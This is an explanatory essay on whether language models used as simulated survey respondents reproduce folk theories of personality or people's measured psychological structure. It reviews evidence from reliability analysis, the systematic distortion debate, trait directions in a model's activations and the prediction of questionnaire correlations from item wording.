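# Whether language models learn idealized theories of human psychology or its measured structure

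## The question and how evidence could settle it

A large language model learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a passage continues. Much of that text is about people, and researchers in psychology, polling and marketing have begun to use the models as stand-ins for people. They have a model fill in a questionnaire, play an economic game or forecast the result of an experiment, and then compare its output with human data. The resemblance is often close, but the simulated people tend to be more consistent or more rational than real ones. One possible reason is that the models have learned people's theories about human psychology, which are neater than human psychology itself. There are also more mundane possible reasons, and the main difficulty is telling them all apart.

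A model told to answer an anxiety questionnaire as an anxious person, for example, will tend to report worry and tension on every item. Real people with high anxiety scores answer less consistently. One may worry constantly yet feel rested, while another may misread an item or fill in the form on a good afternoon. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, found that models answered more consistently than people on average across nine questionnaires, including an anxiety inventory.

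Facts about a person can account for much more of the variation in a model's simulated answers than in real people's answers. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from 31 recorded facts about one real participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The 31 facts accounted for 19 per cent of the variance (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) in the real people's answers, compared with about 70 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports a share of about 92 per cent for questionnaire answers, but its characters were designed to differ in intensity, which by itself raises the share.

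### What text holds about people

A folk theory is what ordinary people believe about how minds and characters work. The belief that liars look away is a good example because researchers have measured how common it is. *A world of lies* (2006) reports surveys across 75 countries and 43 languages in which looking away was the dominant stereotype about liars. But according to research summarized in Science News' *Deception Detection*, looking away is unrelated to lying.

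A textbook theory is a model of people from academic psychology or economics. The Big Five describes personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the theory of expected-value choice, people multiply each possible payoff of a gamble by its probability, add the results and take the gamble with the highest sum. A measured regularity is a pattern in data on what people answered or did. One such regularity is that gaze and lying are unrelated.

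Idealized theories of human psychology overlap with its measured structure. Many folk theories are roughly right, and the Big Five came from data on how people describe themselves and others. When a theory agrees with the data, a model's output can match both without showing which one the model learned. Distinguishing them requires cases where the theory and the data disagree.

Text contains both theories of human psychology and evidence of its measured structure. Folk theory appears in novels, advice columns and people's complaints about their relatives. Textbooks and psychological questionnaires set out the academic theories. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) gives the example of Big Five items that appear word for word in web text. Measured regularities appear in text because scientific papers report them and because people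 leave traces of their own attitudes whenever they write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, with their goals, writing styles and personalities.

The traces are uneven, however. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that training data from the internet reflect what people say there rather than what they do in the world. The data probably capture political opinions well enough, since people state their opinions in writing. A liar's gaze appears in text only if somebody describes it, and that person may well share the folk theory. The mixture of belief and behaviour should therefore vary from subject to subject.

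An idealization is a departure from human data towards a cleaner, stronger or more rational pattern. The term describes a model's output, whatever its cause. For example, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that comparisons on economic tasks frequently find models conforming to rationality better than people do.

### Correlation, reliability and factor structure

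Much of the evidence consists of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two scores go together. At 1, every rise in one score comes with a proportionate rise in the other. At 0, a straight line fitted to the scores doesn't help predict one from the other. Below 0, one score tends to fall as the other rises.

Reliability is the degree to which a questionnaire score is free of random error. Classical test theory, the standard account, treats an observed score as a true score plus an error, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from the true score. Researchers estimate it by giving the same test twice, or by checking whether items about the same thing agree within a single sitting. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual range for established human instruments.

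Random error weakens correlations. For example, random errors in an anxiety score are unrelated to sleep, so they weaken the measured correlation between anxiety and sleep. A score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Lin calculates that with a reliability of 0.40, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.63, however strong the underlying relation. The true-score correlation is the correlation two scales would show if both were free of random error.

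The usual estimate of reliability from a single sitting is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the more the variance of the total exceeds that sum, and the closer alpha comes to 1.

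A high alpha alone is a poor sign of over-tidiness. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) explains that two data sets can reach the same alpha in different ways, and that the warning sign is strong correlations between items combined with shrunken item variances, as in simulated people whose answers rise and fall together. An ordinary alpha also proves little. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), the models' alpha stayed within 0.02 of the human value, while the item variances fell to about half their human size and the lowest answer category almost disappeared.

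Factor structure is the grouping of questionnaire items into a few underlying dimensions. For example, answers to items about enjoying parties and talking to strangers correlate, so statisticians summarize them as one dimension, extraversion. These groups can merge in a language model's answers. Lin describes how near-total agreement with every flattering item merges separate traits into one general factor. Suchecki and Florès found a milder effect with their 15 attitude questions. Human answers spread over nearly ten effective dimensions, while both models' answers spread over about five.

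### How a model comes to answer as a person

Developers build an AI assistant in two stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which only predicts text. Post-training adjusts the base model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's replies helpful and accurate. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that human raters prefer. Marks and colleagues regard the resulting Assistant as a character, one of many that the underlying model can simulate.

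Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a described person. The description may be a single line about age and gender. In Suchecki and Florès's study, it included country, schooling, household income and how much the person cares about following traditions. A silicon sample is a set of model-generated answers that replaces answers from human survey respondents. A digital twin is a simulated respondent that researchers build from one real person's earlier answers.

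### Four explanations of an over-tidy simulation

A simulated population might show stronger correlations than the human one, or give answers that are too consistent with each other. At least four explanations would fit either result, and they predict different further evidence.

If the model has learned a theory, it should reproduce the theory's mistakes, such as a link between lying and shifty eyes that people believe in but the data don't show. It should also neglect real relations that nobody has a story to explain. Suchecki and Florès report suggestive evidence. Among real Europeans, the best predictor of feeling personally responsible for reducing climate change was the country they live in. For both models, it was how much the person cares for nature, which is what most of us would have guessed. This isn't proof, because a program that merely matched words of similar meaning would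 also connect climate with nature.

The model may instead remove measurement noise, as Liu and colleagues propose. They describe it as an "idealized participant" that bypasses the inattention and passing moods of human respondents. If they are right, the model's correlations should equal the human true-score correlations, which are estimated by dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. This correction leaves zero correlations at zero, preserves signs, and strengthens correlations between unreliable scales more than those between reliable ones. So a relation that is present in the model but absent in people counts against noise removal, as does a uniform strengthening across scales of very different reliability.

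Taking random error out of a score can only reduce its variance, so noise removal alone can't explain why Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of Suchecki and Florès's 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès also calculated that, for noise alone to explain why GPT-5-mini is so much more predictable than people, error would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in human answers to a typical question. Single survey questions are noisier than whole questionnaires, but that is an extreme figure. Noise removal may still explain part of the gap in predictability.

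A more deflating possibility is that the model predicts from few facts. The best guess about a stranger from a short description is, on average, the typical answer of people who fit it, and typical answers vary less than people's actual answers. Guesses that are more accurate about individuals can therefore give a less realistic picture of the population, which is a familiar problem in statistics. *Predicting missing values. A good idea?* (Van Buuren, 2026) shows that filling gaps in a data set with best guesses distorts both variance and correlation. In a simulation in the *Imputation is not prediction* section of Van Buuren's textbook, plain regression predictions came closer to the missing values than predictions with random noise added (a typical error of 0.725 against 1.025), even though the plain predictions give a biased estimate of how the variables relate.

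Predictions can correlate more strongly than the things they predict, even when the forecaster uses no theory of personality. In an extreme case, a forecaster gets one number per person, such as an anxiety score, and makes straight-line predictions of sleep, optimism and irritability from it. Each prediction depends on the same number, so the predictions correlate at exactly 1 or −1, whatever the real correlations are. Researchers can test for this effect by fitting an ordinary regression to human data and giving it the same facts that the language model had. If the regression's predictions correlate as strongly as the language model's, the strength of those correlations needs no psychological explanation.

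This explanation is unlikely to be complete for opinion questions. Suchecki and Florès's regression on the 31 facts produced answers that correlated 0.44 with individuals' actual answers, compared with 0.28 and 0.26 for the two models. A model that gave its best guess would have come closer to the regression's result. Properly calibrated best guesses also cannot vary more than the answers they predict.

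The remaining possible cause is post-training. Raters like agreeable, sensible replies, and a model trained to produce them may keep doing so whatever character it plays. If this is the cause, base models should not have the problem. However, they may only have less of it, since Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that post-training worsens a narrowing of answers that base models already show. Base and post-trained models are also hard to compare because base models have not been trained to follow instructions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave base models the opening of an interview to continue and post-trained models a direct instruction, so the models differed in how they were prompted as well as how they were trained.

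Several of these explanations could be true of the same model. A base model might contain a folk theory that post-training then strengthens, and a short persona description would make any simulation even tidier. So evidence against noise removal does not, by itself, support a learned theory. Evidence for a learned theory would be a specific false or exaggerated belief that appears in the output, in the same direction as people hold it, and to a degree that neither unreliability nor a plain regression can explain.

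### Self-report, role-play and prediction

Researchers give models three different tasks, whose results are easy to confuse. In self-report, the model answers a questionnaire as itself. In role-play, it answers as some described person. In prediction, it estimates how people would answer, for example what share of American Republicans would agree with a statement. The tasks may differ only in the wording of the instruction. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses the same questionnaires with two instructions. One tells the model to answer as a typical human would, and the other, called "LLM analog", has it answer for itself.

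A model's self-reports are weak evidence of what it has learned about people. Lin remarks that a model may endorse "I worry about the future", although human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and a body that can be harmed. The same review cites models that agreed they were extroverts and also agreed they were introverts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between models' self-described traits and their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports somewhat better agreement. When models were asked fine-grained questions in the same session, their statements matched their behaviour about as well as human intentions match human actions, but Big Five questionnaires did roughly ten times worse.

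Role-play and prediction are more closely related, and the difference between them matters more. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a "knowledge-to-simulation gap": models could state the spread of human opinion more accurately than they could reproduce it answer by answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first task estimation and the second emulation, and found that post-trained models were generally better at estimation while base models were better at emulation. Jang and colleagues measured the gap on 100 American opinion questions, using a distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The combined answers of role-played respondents were 0.46 from the survey results, while the same model's direct description of the distribution was 0.22 from them.

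A model can therefore produce a caricatured role-play even if it has fairly good information about the real population. If the error persists when someone asks directly for the human figure, a mistaken picture of people becomes the more likely explanation. Anthis and colleagues recommend asking the model for an expert's prediction instead of a role-play, to reduce its tendency to please the user. But the model may have memorized the published result, a problem Hullman and colleagues raise for simulations generally, so a correct forecast of a famous experiment may show only that the paper was in the training text.

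## Which traits people think go together, and the same pattern inside a model

An implicit personality theory is a set of beliefs about which traits go together in a person. Most of us, for example, expect a kind person to be honest as well. In the 1940s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to form an impression of someone described as intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical and cautious. The list also included "warm" for some participants and "cold" for others, and the two groups formed very different impressions. Replacing "warm" and "cold" with "polite" and "blunt" made much less difference.

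Beliefs about which traits go together are a folk theory, and psychologists have long disputed how well they match people's behaviour. At least one language model organizes traits in much the same way as people do, so how well the model's organization matches behaviour depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

### The systematic distortion hypothesis

In 1965 the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade argued that personality psychologists had confused facts about language with facts about people. He and Richard Shweder later developed the argument into the systematic distortion hypothesis, in publications of 1979 and 1980. Shweder (2020), in *Roy G. D'Andrade*, explains that people who rate someone from memory confuse "what is like what" with "what goes with what". The words talkative, adventurous and sociable have similar meanings, so raters tend to give the same person similar scores on all three.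 A psychologist who analyses the ratings then finds a trait of extraversion. An objective record of behaviour might show that some recluses are talkative at dinner parties, and that people who take physical risks are no bolder than others socially.

The psychologist Walter Mischel had reached a related conclusion in 1968 from studies of behaviour. Children who often seek help from their teacher, for example, are not typically the ones who seek attention or physical closeness, although adults would call all three behaviours dependent. D'Andrade found that such behaviours do correlate well when people fill in rating forms from memory, and took this as a sign that the forms were misleading.

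The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing three tables, or matrices, whose rows and columns list the same kinds of behaviour. For the first, observers count how often each person shows each behaviour, as it happens, and each cell holds the correlation between two of the counts. For the second, the observers rate the same people from memory, and each cell holds the correlation between two of the ratings. The third holds judgements of how similar in meaning the descriptions of each pair of behaviours are. Researchers compare two tables by correlating their matching cells.

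Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, give the averages from seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed. The table of remembered ratings correlated 0.75 with similarity in meaning, while the table of recorded behaviour correlated only 0.26 with it. The two tables correlated about 0.25 with each other. In the psychologist Theodore Newcomb's data on 30 boys at a summer camp, loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated 0.08 with talking a lot at the table, but 0.92 in later ratings of the same boys.

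Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that people differ in stable ways but denied that these differences are organized into the traits raters perceive.

### Romer and Revelle's reply

Daniel Romer and William Revelle thought the problem was in the on-the-spot records. Observers usually put each act under the one label that fits it best. A boy who gives a firm order gets a mark for dominance and none for extraversion, even if the order showed a bit of both. On the later rating forms, however, raters judge every trait. The two tables therefore come from different methods, and the on-the-spot method hides relations between similar categories.

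In a standard model of social traits, eight categories form a circle, and neighbours such as dominance and extraversion correlate at 0.71. If an observer sees one act from each category and gives each act a single label, the correlation between any two categories is −1/7, or about −0.14, however close they are in meaning.

Romer and Revelle tested the idea on eight graduate students, who read 32 short reports about eight invented men (for example, that Rick was self-confident at the meeting). Four students chose the trait that best described each report, and the other four rated each report on all eight traits. All the students then rated the men from memory. The average correlations between tables were as follows.

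| Tables compared | One label per report | Ratings on every trait |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning and remembered ratings | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Meaning and immediate judgements | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate judgements and remembered ratings | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Students who chose single labels reproduced the pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had interpreted as a distortion of memory, but students who rated every trait did not.

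The experiment shows that the recording method can create the pattern by itself. It doesn't show how real behaviour is organized, because Romer and Revelle made their invented men consistent. Any man who was self-confident was also domineering, assertive and firm. Rating every act on every trait also allows the meanings of the trait words to influence the data from the start. An observer who rates a firm order as somewhat extraverted may be describing it correctly or applying a folk theory, and the ratings would be the same either way. Romer and Revelle accept that distortion sometimes occurs, and that it can occur during observation as well as in memory.

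Their criticism fits some of the original evidence. In Shweder and D'Andrade's 1980 study of a videotaped family, advising and suggesting correlated at zero in the on-the-spot records and at 0.51 in ratings made from memory. It is hard to believe that such similar acts are unrelated. The family also had only four members, too few for a trustworthy correlation.

### How accurate the folk theory is

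Later research found that people's beliefs about which traits go together are fairly accurate. *Fact and fiction in implicit personality theory* (1987) reports a study of eight videotaped discussion groups with six members each. For 16 types of behaviour, judges estimated how likely a person who does one is to do another. Their beliefs about which behaviours go together matched the correlations in behaviour recorded on the spot by other people. But when judges estimated how likely a type of behaviour was, they neglected how common it is.

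Even the meanings of words carry information about behaviour. In *Explaining perceived cross-situational consistency*, Semin and Krahé (1988) asked 60 students to rate how similar in meaning 21 pairs of behaviours were, such as keeping a neat desk and taking thorough notes in class. Earlier studies had measured how strongly the behaviours in each pair went together in real people. The students' average ratings correlated with those measurements at 0.86 for conscientiousness, 0.68 for friendliness and 0.61 for extraversion. These correlations probably overstate the agreement, since each is based on only seven pairs, which earlier researchers had chosen to range from unrelated to strongly related. Semin and Krahé point out that psychologists rely on language when they decide which behaviours to record as signs of conscientiousness. The agreement between language and behaviour may partly reflect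 that choice.

People seem to rely on similarity in meaning much more when judging which traits go together than when judging which actions do. Semin and Greenslade (1985), in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, had 225 students judge how an imagined person would behave in some situation. Similarity in meaning predicted which adjectives the students applied together, such as lively and talkative, with an average correlation of 0.83. For verbs such as joke, smoke and disagree, the average was only 0.24. The comparison did not include anyone's actual behaviour, so the result concerns how people judge.

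Memory has some of the effect Shweder and D'Andrade proposed. According to *Inferring interpersonal traits from behavior* (1993), when people rated a single person immediately after reading about that person's acts, their ratings closely reflected the acts. When they had to keep several people in mind, their ratings reflected the relations between the trait concepts instead.

So the claim that traits are largely fictions looks too strong, but people who judge others using trait adjectives, or from an overloaded memory, do fill in what they don't know from the meanings of words. Their judgments are often roughly right, so a language model that learned only the folk theory would also learn much of the measured structure.

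### Trait directions inside a language model

*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) used language models from before the current generation to measure how similar adjectives are, and compared the result with people's ratings of themselves and others on 435 adjectives. The three largest factors matched the human ones with coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. If the models had just learned the Big Five from textbooks, all five traits should have been recovered.

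Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, looked for the structure in a model's internal workings. Their human data are 77.4 million ratings from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. After discarding unreliable ratings and unsuitable scales, they had 2,000 characters, typically with about 26 ratings per character on each scale. They averaged these ratings and calculated the correlation between every two scales across the characters. If people rate the same characters as both brave and loyal, for instance, the correlation between those two scales is high.

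The averages contain very little random error. When Geng and colleagues randomly split the raters in half and built a table from each half, the two tables correlated at 0.998, so noise in the human ratings can't explain any sizeable difference between the human table and the model's.

Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Alibaba. For each scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten scenarios in which people at opposite ends would act differently. Qwen then wrote what it would do in each scenario while playing a character from one end of the scale, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses, and the researchers kept only those that clearly expressed one end. This left enough responses for 385 scales.

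As a model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Geng and colleagues took the 3,584 activations at the twentieth layer and averaged them over the responses for each end of a scale. Subtracting one average from the other gives what they call a trait direction:

trait direction = average activations at one end − average activations at the other end.

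The correlation between two directions measures how similarly the model represents the two traits. The correlations between all pairs form a table like the human one.

Geng and colleagues compared the tables by the same basic method as Shweder and D'Andrade, correlating the 73,920 matching cells. The resulting Mantel correlation was 0.77. To test its significance, they repeatedly shuffled the rows and columns of one table together, and none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation that high. Synonyms explain only a little of the match, since the correlation was still 0.71 when they excluded pairs of scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable.

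Using characters inflates the figure. Geng and colleagues write that they supplied no information about how traits relate, but they chose the characters for each scale from the same human ratings they later compared with the model. If people rate one character as both cunning and ruthless, Qwen may play that character for both traits, and the two directions will be similar for that reason alone. On 220 scales where both methods worked, the correlation was 0.775 with character names and trait words, and 0.635 with trait words only. The lower figure is better evidence of the model's own associations, and it is still a strong match.

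Given trait words alone, Qwen often failed to play the nasty end of a scale, and on 18 of 54 morally loaded scales it produced too few usable responses at that end. Geng and colleagues blame its alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model harmless. They did not test a base model, so the study can't show how much of the structure existed before post-training. The directions may also reflect how Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini characterize each trait, since one wrote the scenarios and the other selected the responses.

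### Warmth and competence

Geng and colleagues summarized the 385 directions using principal component analysis, which finds the few axes along which the directions differ most. The first axis accounted for 37 per cent of the variance and separated competence from incompetence, with scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant and precise to vague. The second accounted for 22 per cent and concerned warmth, with scales such as kind to cruel and friendly to unfriendly. No other axis reached 10 per cent.

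The model's main axes resemble those that psychologists have found in research on how people form impressions of others. In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found a social and an intellectual axis in people's judgements of how similar trait words are. The Big Five could also describe the model, since the two descriptions can hold at different levels of detail.

The match also doesn't show whether the model exaggerates how strongly traits go together. A Mantel correlation compares the pattern of the relations and ignores their overall strength, so it would still be 0.77 if every correlation in the model's table were half as strong. It therefore can't detect most of the over-tidiness described in the previous section, which is mainly a matter of strength.

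### Reading characters from their lines

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the directions work on text unlike the responses they were derived from. They collected at least 300 words of lines from Wikiquote for each of 256 characters Qwen had not played. They ran each character's lines through Qwen and compared its average activations with each trait direction to get a personality profile. They then correlated the profile with human ratings of the same character.

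The median correlation was 0.33 across all 385 scales, and 0.40 across the 195 scales on which the two tables had agreed best. For Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, the correlation was 0.77. The lines contain almost no trait words, so the method can't have worked by spotting them. But a model trained on text about *The Godfather* may recognize the character from a famous line. The significance test shuffled traits, not characters, so a profile that suits most fictional characters could also account for part of the agreement.

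The correlation was negative for about 7 per cent of characters on the best-aligned scales, which Geng and colleagues attribute to a difference between how characters talk and who they are. Robin Hood's companion Little John speaks bluntly, and his lines gave a cold and selfish profile, although people who know the story see him as warm. Aladdin's clever talk made him appear studious and disciplined, but people rate him as a goof-off. Human raters also know what the characters do, which the quoted lines don't reveal.

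### What a match with impressions can establish

Geng and colleagues state explicitly that their human table measures shared impressions, not anyone's true disposition. Fictional characters hardly have a true disposition. Writers invent them with much the same folk theory that audiences use to judge them, so the ratings may be neater than ratings of real people.

The match is good evidence that Qwen has learned the folk structure. But that structure overlaps with the measured one, so the match doesn't show whether Qwen has also learned how traits and behaviour go together in real people. Geng and colleagues also asked for extreme examples of each trait and discarded the mild ones. Even a model that had learned every measured correlation would have learned what "cunning" and "kind" mean, and might portray those traits in much the same way. Knowledge of real populations could be stored elsewhere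 in the network. Geng and colleagues say they did not test whether the model uses the trait directions when it produces answers.

A more decisive study would return to the three tables and add a fourth for the model. Researchers would record many kinds of behaviour in real people, collect other people's beliefs about which of them go together, and have the model judge the same pairs. They could then fit a regression across the pairs:

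model's correlation = a + b × believed correlation + c × behavioural correlation + d × similarity in meaning.

If b were clearly positive and c close to zero, the model would be tracking people's beliefs about which traits go together. If c were positive as well, the model would also have learned something about behaviour that the folk theory leaves out. The similarity term is needed because a model could match people's beliefs from word meanings alone.

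The researchers would have to correct the behavioural correlations for unreliability, since a regression tends to give a noisy measure less weight than a cleaner one, even when the noisy one measures the real cause. They would also need many pairs of traits for which people's beliefs differ from the behavioural correlations. Choosing the behaviours from recordings instead of a list of traits would partly answer Semin and Krahé's objection. Romer and Revelle described an ideal way of recording behaviours, in which each observer watches for only one kind and rates it continuously, so that no observer's ideas about traits can link two kinds of behaviour.

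Some suitable recordings already exist. For *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, 248 people wore a small audio recorder during a week of everyday life, and observers rated their personality from the recordings. Personality ratings would again reflect the observers' folk theory of which traits go together, so observers would have to code the recordings again for specific acts, such as laughing or interrupting.

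The model should do the task twice, once by playing many different people and once by estimating the correlations between traits directly. If its estimates matched how traits correlate in people's behaviour, but its role-play matched how people believe they correlate, the model would have learned both structures and would be using the one people believe in for role-play.

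## Predicting questionnaire results from the wording of the questions

The wording alone suggests that someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job". The systematic distortion hypothesis concerned the same kind of link between words in people's ratings of others. Shweder and D'Andrade relied on human judges to say which descriptions were similar in meaning. Computer programs can now estimate the similarity of any two sentences, and researchers use these estimates to predict how people's answers to hundreds of questions will correlate. The better these predictions are, the less information about people a language model needs to match human questionnaire data.

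### How an item becomes a predicted correlation

Psychologists call each statement in a questionnaire an item, and a group of items about the same thing a scale. To compare two items, a language model first converts each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the model so that sentences with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

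cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Correlations also range from −1 to 1, so the simplest prediction is that the correlation between two items will equal the cosine between their vectors.

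An invented example with two numbers per item illustrates the main difficulty. The first number measures how much the item is about social life, and the second is positive for outgoing behaviour and negative for withdrawn behaviour.

| Item | Vector | Cosine with the first item |
|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | (3, 1) | 1 |
| I make friends easily | (2, 1) | 0.99 |
| I keep in the background | (3, −1) | 0.80 |

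The prediction for making friends is too high, but it has the right sign. The prediction for keeping in the background is badly wrong, because people who call themselves the life of the party tend to deny keeping in the background. The two items are opposites, but they share a topic, and these vectors give topic more weight than direction. With vectors that gave direction more weight, such as (1, 3), (1, 2) and (1, −3), the cosines would be 0.99 and −0.80.

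Real vectors can also make opposite statements look similar. Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, tried these three items on a standard model that represents each sentence with 768 numbers. "I am the life of the party" had a cosine of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", so the opposite statement scored as slightly more similar. Such models rarely produce negative cosines because their vectors encode many features of language that tend to go together across sentences.

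To predict how two whole scales will correlate, researchers can average the vectors of each scale's items and take the cosine of the two averages. Predicted item correlations also yield a predicted Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Five items with an average predicted correlation of 0.4 would therefore have an alpha of about 0.77, before anyone had answered them.

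### Surveys about leadership and work

In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) proposed a semantic theory of survey response, according to which items correlate mainly because their meanings overlap. Under this theory, once a respondent has answered the first item, the meaning of the later items largely determines how the respondent answers them, much as anyone who accepts that today is Monday will accept that tomorrow is Tuesday.

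They tested the theory with two kinds of algorithm that predate today's language models. One, latent semantic analysis, infers what words mean from the contexts in which they appear, here American newspapers, business magazines and press releases. It can rate "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" as very similar (0.80) though they share no words. The other used WordNet, a database of word meanings that linguists compiled by hand. The researchers then used regression to measure how much of the variance in the correlations between items these similarities explained.

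| Survey | Respondents | Explained by wording | Explained by wording and scale membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, at a financial company | 1,649 | 79% | 86% |
| Leadership and motivation, at a government research agency | 255 | 53% | 68% |
| Leadership and job satisfaction, in the Norwegian armed forces | 981 | 47% | 87% |
| Big Five personality test, at a business school | 5,332 | 0.4% | – |

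Arnulf and colleagues summarize the results for the workplace surveys as 60 to 86 per cent, which is closest to the last column. The column for wording alone is a better guide, because a regression that includes which two scales each correlation comes from can reproduce the average correlation between those scales exactly, whatever the items mean. The researchers got an exact match but took it as a success for the theory.

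Even the figures for wording alone depend partly on human judgment. The algorithms rated "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, but 264 of the 990 item pairs in the leadership questionnaire correlated negatively. Describing a manager as unapproachable correlated −0.42 with saying that the manager uses appropriate methods of leadership, while the algorithms gave the two items similarities between 0.38 and 0.75. Arnulf and colleagues therefore made the similarity negative for any pair that combined an item from either of two passive leadership scales with an item from another scale. This rule gave the right sign to 255 of the 264 pairs. But they drew it from leadership theory and common sense, and getting the signs right could account for much of the 79 per cent.

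Arnulf and colleagues worry that surveys like these record language rather than behaviour. In the research agency's data, employees with inspiring leaders reported more effort, but this relation disappeared once the analysis took their motivation into account. A management researcher would normally conclude that inspiring leaders increase effort by motivating people. But the similarities between the items fitted the same pattern, and motivating people is part of what we mean by leadership. The algorithms also worked from American English, while the respondents were Norwegian. Arnulf and colleagues suggest that when a survey gives similar results in two countries, it may show only that the translation was accurate.

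Wording predicts which answers go together but not who will give them. Two employees can understand "I like to work here" in the same way and give opposite answers, so the survey can still measure who likes the job. But it's doubtful whether the survey makes a discovery when it finds that people who like their jobs are less inclined to leave. Respondents' answers also sometimes differ from what the wording predicts. Wording alone predicted a correlation of 0.42 between items describing managers who actively watch for mistakes and items about good results, but the actual average was 0.16.

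Arnulf and colleagues had expected the personality test to be an exception, because designers of such tests often choose items from a wide range of situations to avoid synonyms. But weak algorithms could also have caused the failure. *Deep Semantics Analysis for Scale Development* (2026) supports this explanation. It used vectors from modern language models and reports a rank correlation of 0.57 between the cosines and people's answers on a 58-item questionnaire.

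### A model trained on people's answers

Hommel and Arslan tried to solve the problem of signs by training the 768-number model further, in two stages. The resulting model, SurveyBot3000, predicts correlations from the text of questionnaires.

In the first stage, Hommel and Arslan taught the model about opposites, using about 570,000 pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory, neutral or implying one another. They reversed the sign of the original cosine for each contradictory pair and trained the model to reproduce the new values. The cosine between "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day", for instance, went from 0.46 to −0.46.

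In the second stage, Hommel and Arslan trained the model on human answers, in the form of 74,339 correlations between items from public data sets. They kept the items used for testing out of the training data. This stage was meant to correct errors in the original model, which gave similar scores to the pairing of "I often feel blue" with "I feel that my life lacks direction" (0.28) and with "I often forget to put things back in their proper place" (0.26), apparently because the items in the second pair share the word "often".

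In a pilot test on 87,153 new item pairs, mostly about personality, the predicted correlations correlated with the actual ones at 0.71. For whole scales, the figure was 0.89. The original model reached only 0.19 and 0.33.

Hommel and Arslan then planned a harder test, with 246 items from fields including clinical psychology, workplace research and attitudes to military AI. They deposited the model's predictions before collecting any answers. The study had 450 new participants, according to Vuorre's (2025) summary of its peer review, *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*. In the published version, *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales From Text*, the figure fell to 0.59 for items and 0.84 for scales, and was also 0.84 for reliabilities. Scales are easier to predict because the errors for individual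 items partly cancel out. The average error for a pair of items was 0.17, nearly as large as the average correlation of 0.18 between random pairs in Arnulf and colleagues' leadership questionnaire.

These results show that a program can predict much of the structure of a questionnaire from its text. They don't show that the structure comes only from word meaning, because SurveyBot3000 had learned from tens of thousands of correlations in human responses. Hommel and Arslan say the second stage was partly meant to teach the model about personality structure. If orderly people also tend to be punctual, a model could learn this from the training data and apply it to a new item about tidiness, even if the words for order and punctuality had little in common.

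Zak Hussain, one of the reviewers, made the related objection that the original model may have seen questionnaire items together in its training text. He added that small language models encode more than the meanings of words, possibly including how desirable a statement sounds. In reply, Hommel and Arslan searched the original model's training data and concluded that seeing the items together did not explain the results.

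People can also make these predictions without any data. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* compares laypeople and academic experts with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a specialized model called PersonalityMap. The two general models did better than most individuals. But when the researchers took each group's median prediction, the experts and PersonalityMap did better on most measures than the general models and the laypeople. A median removes individual quirks, and training on text by millions of people may do something similar. A model could therefore beat most individuals even if it had learned only the folk theory they share.

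### Attitudes that have little in common on paper

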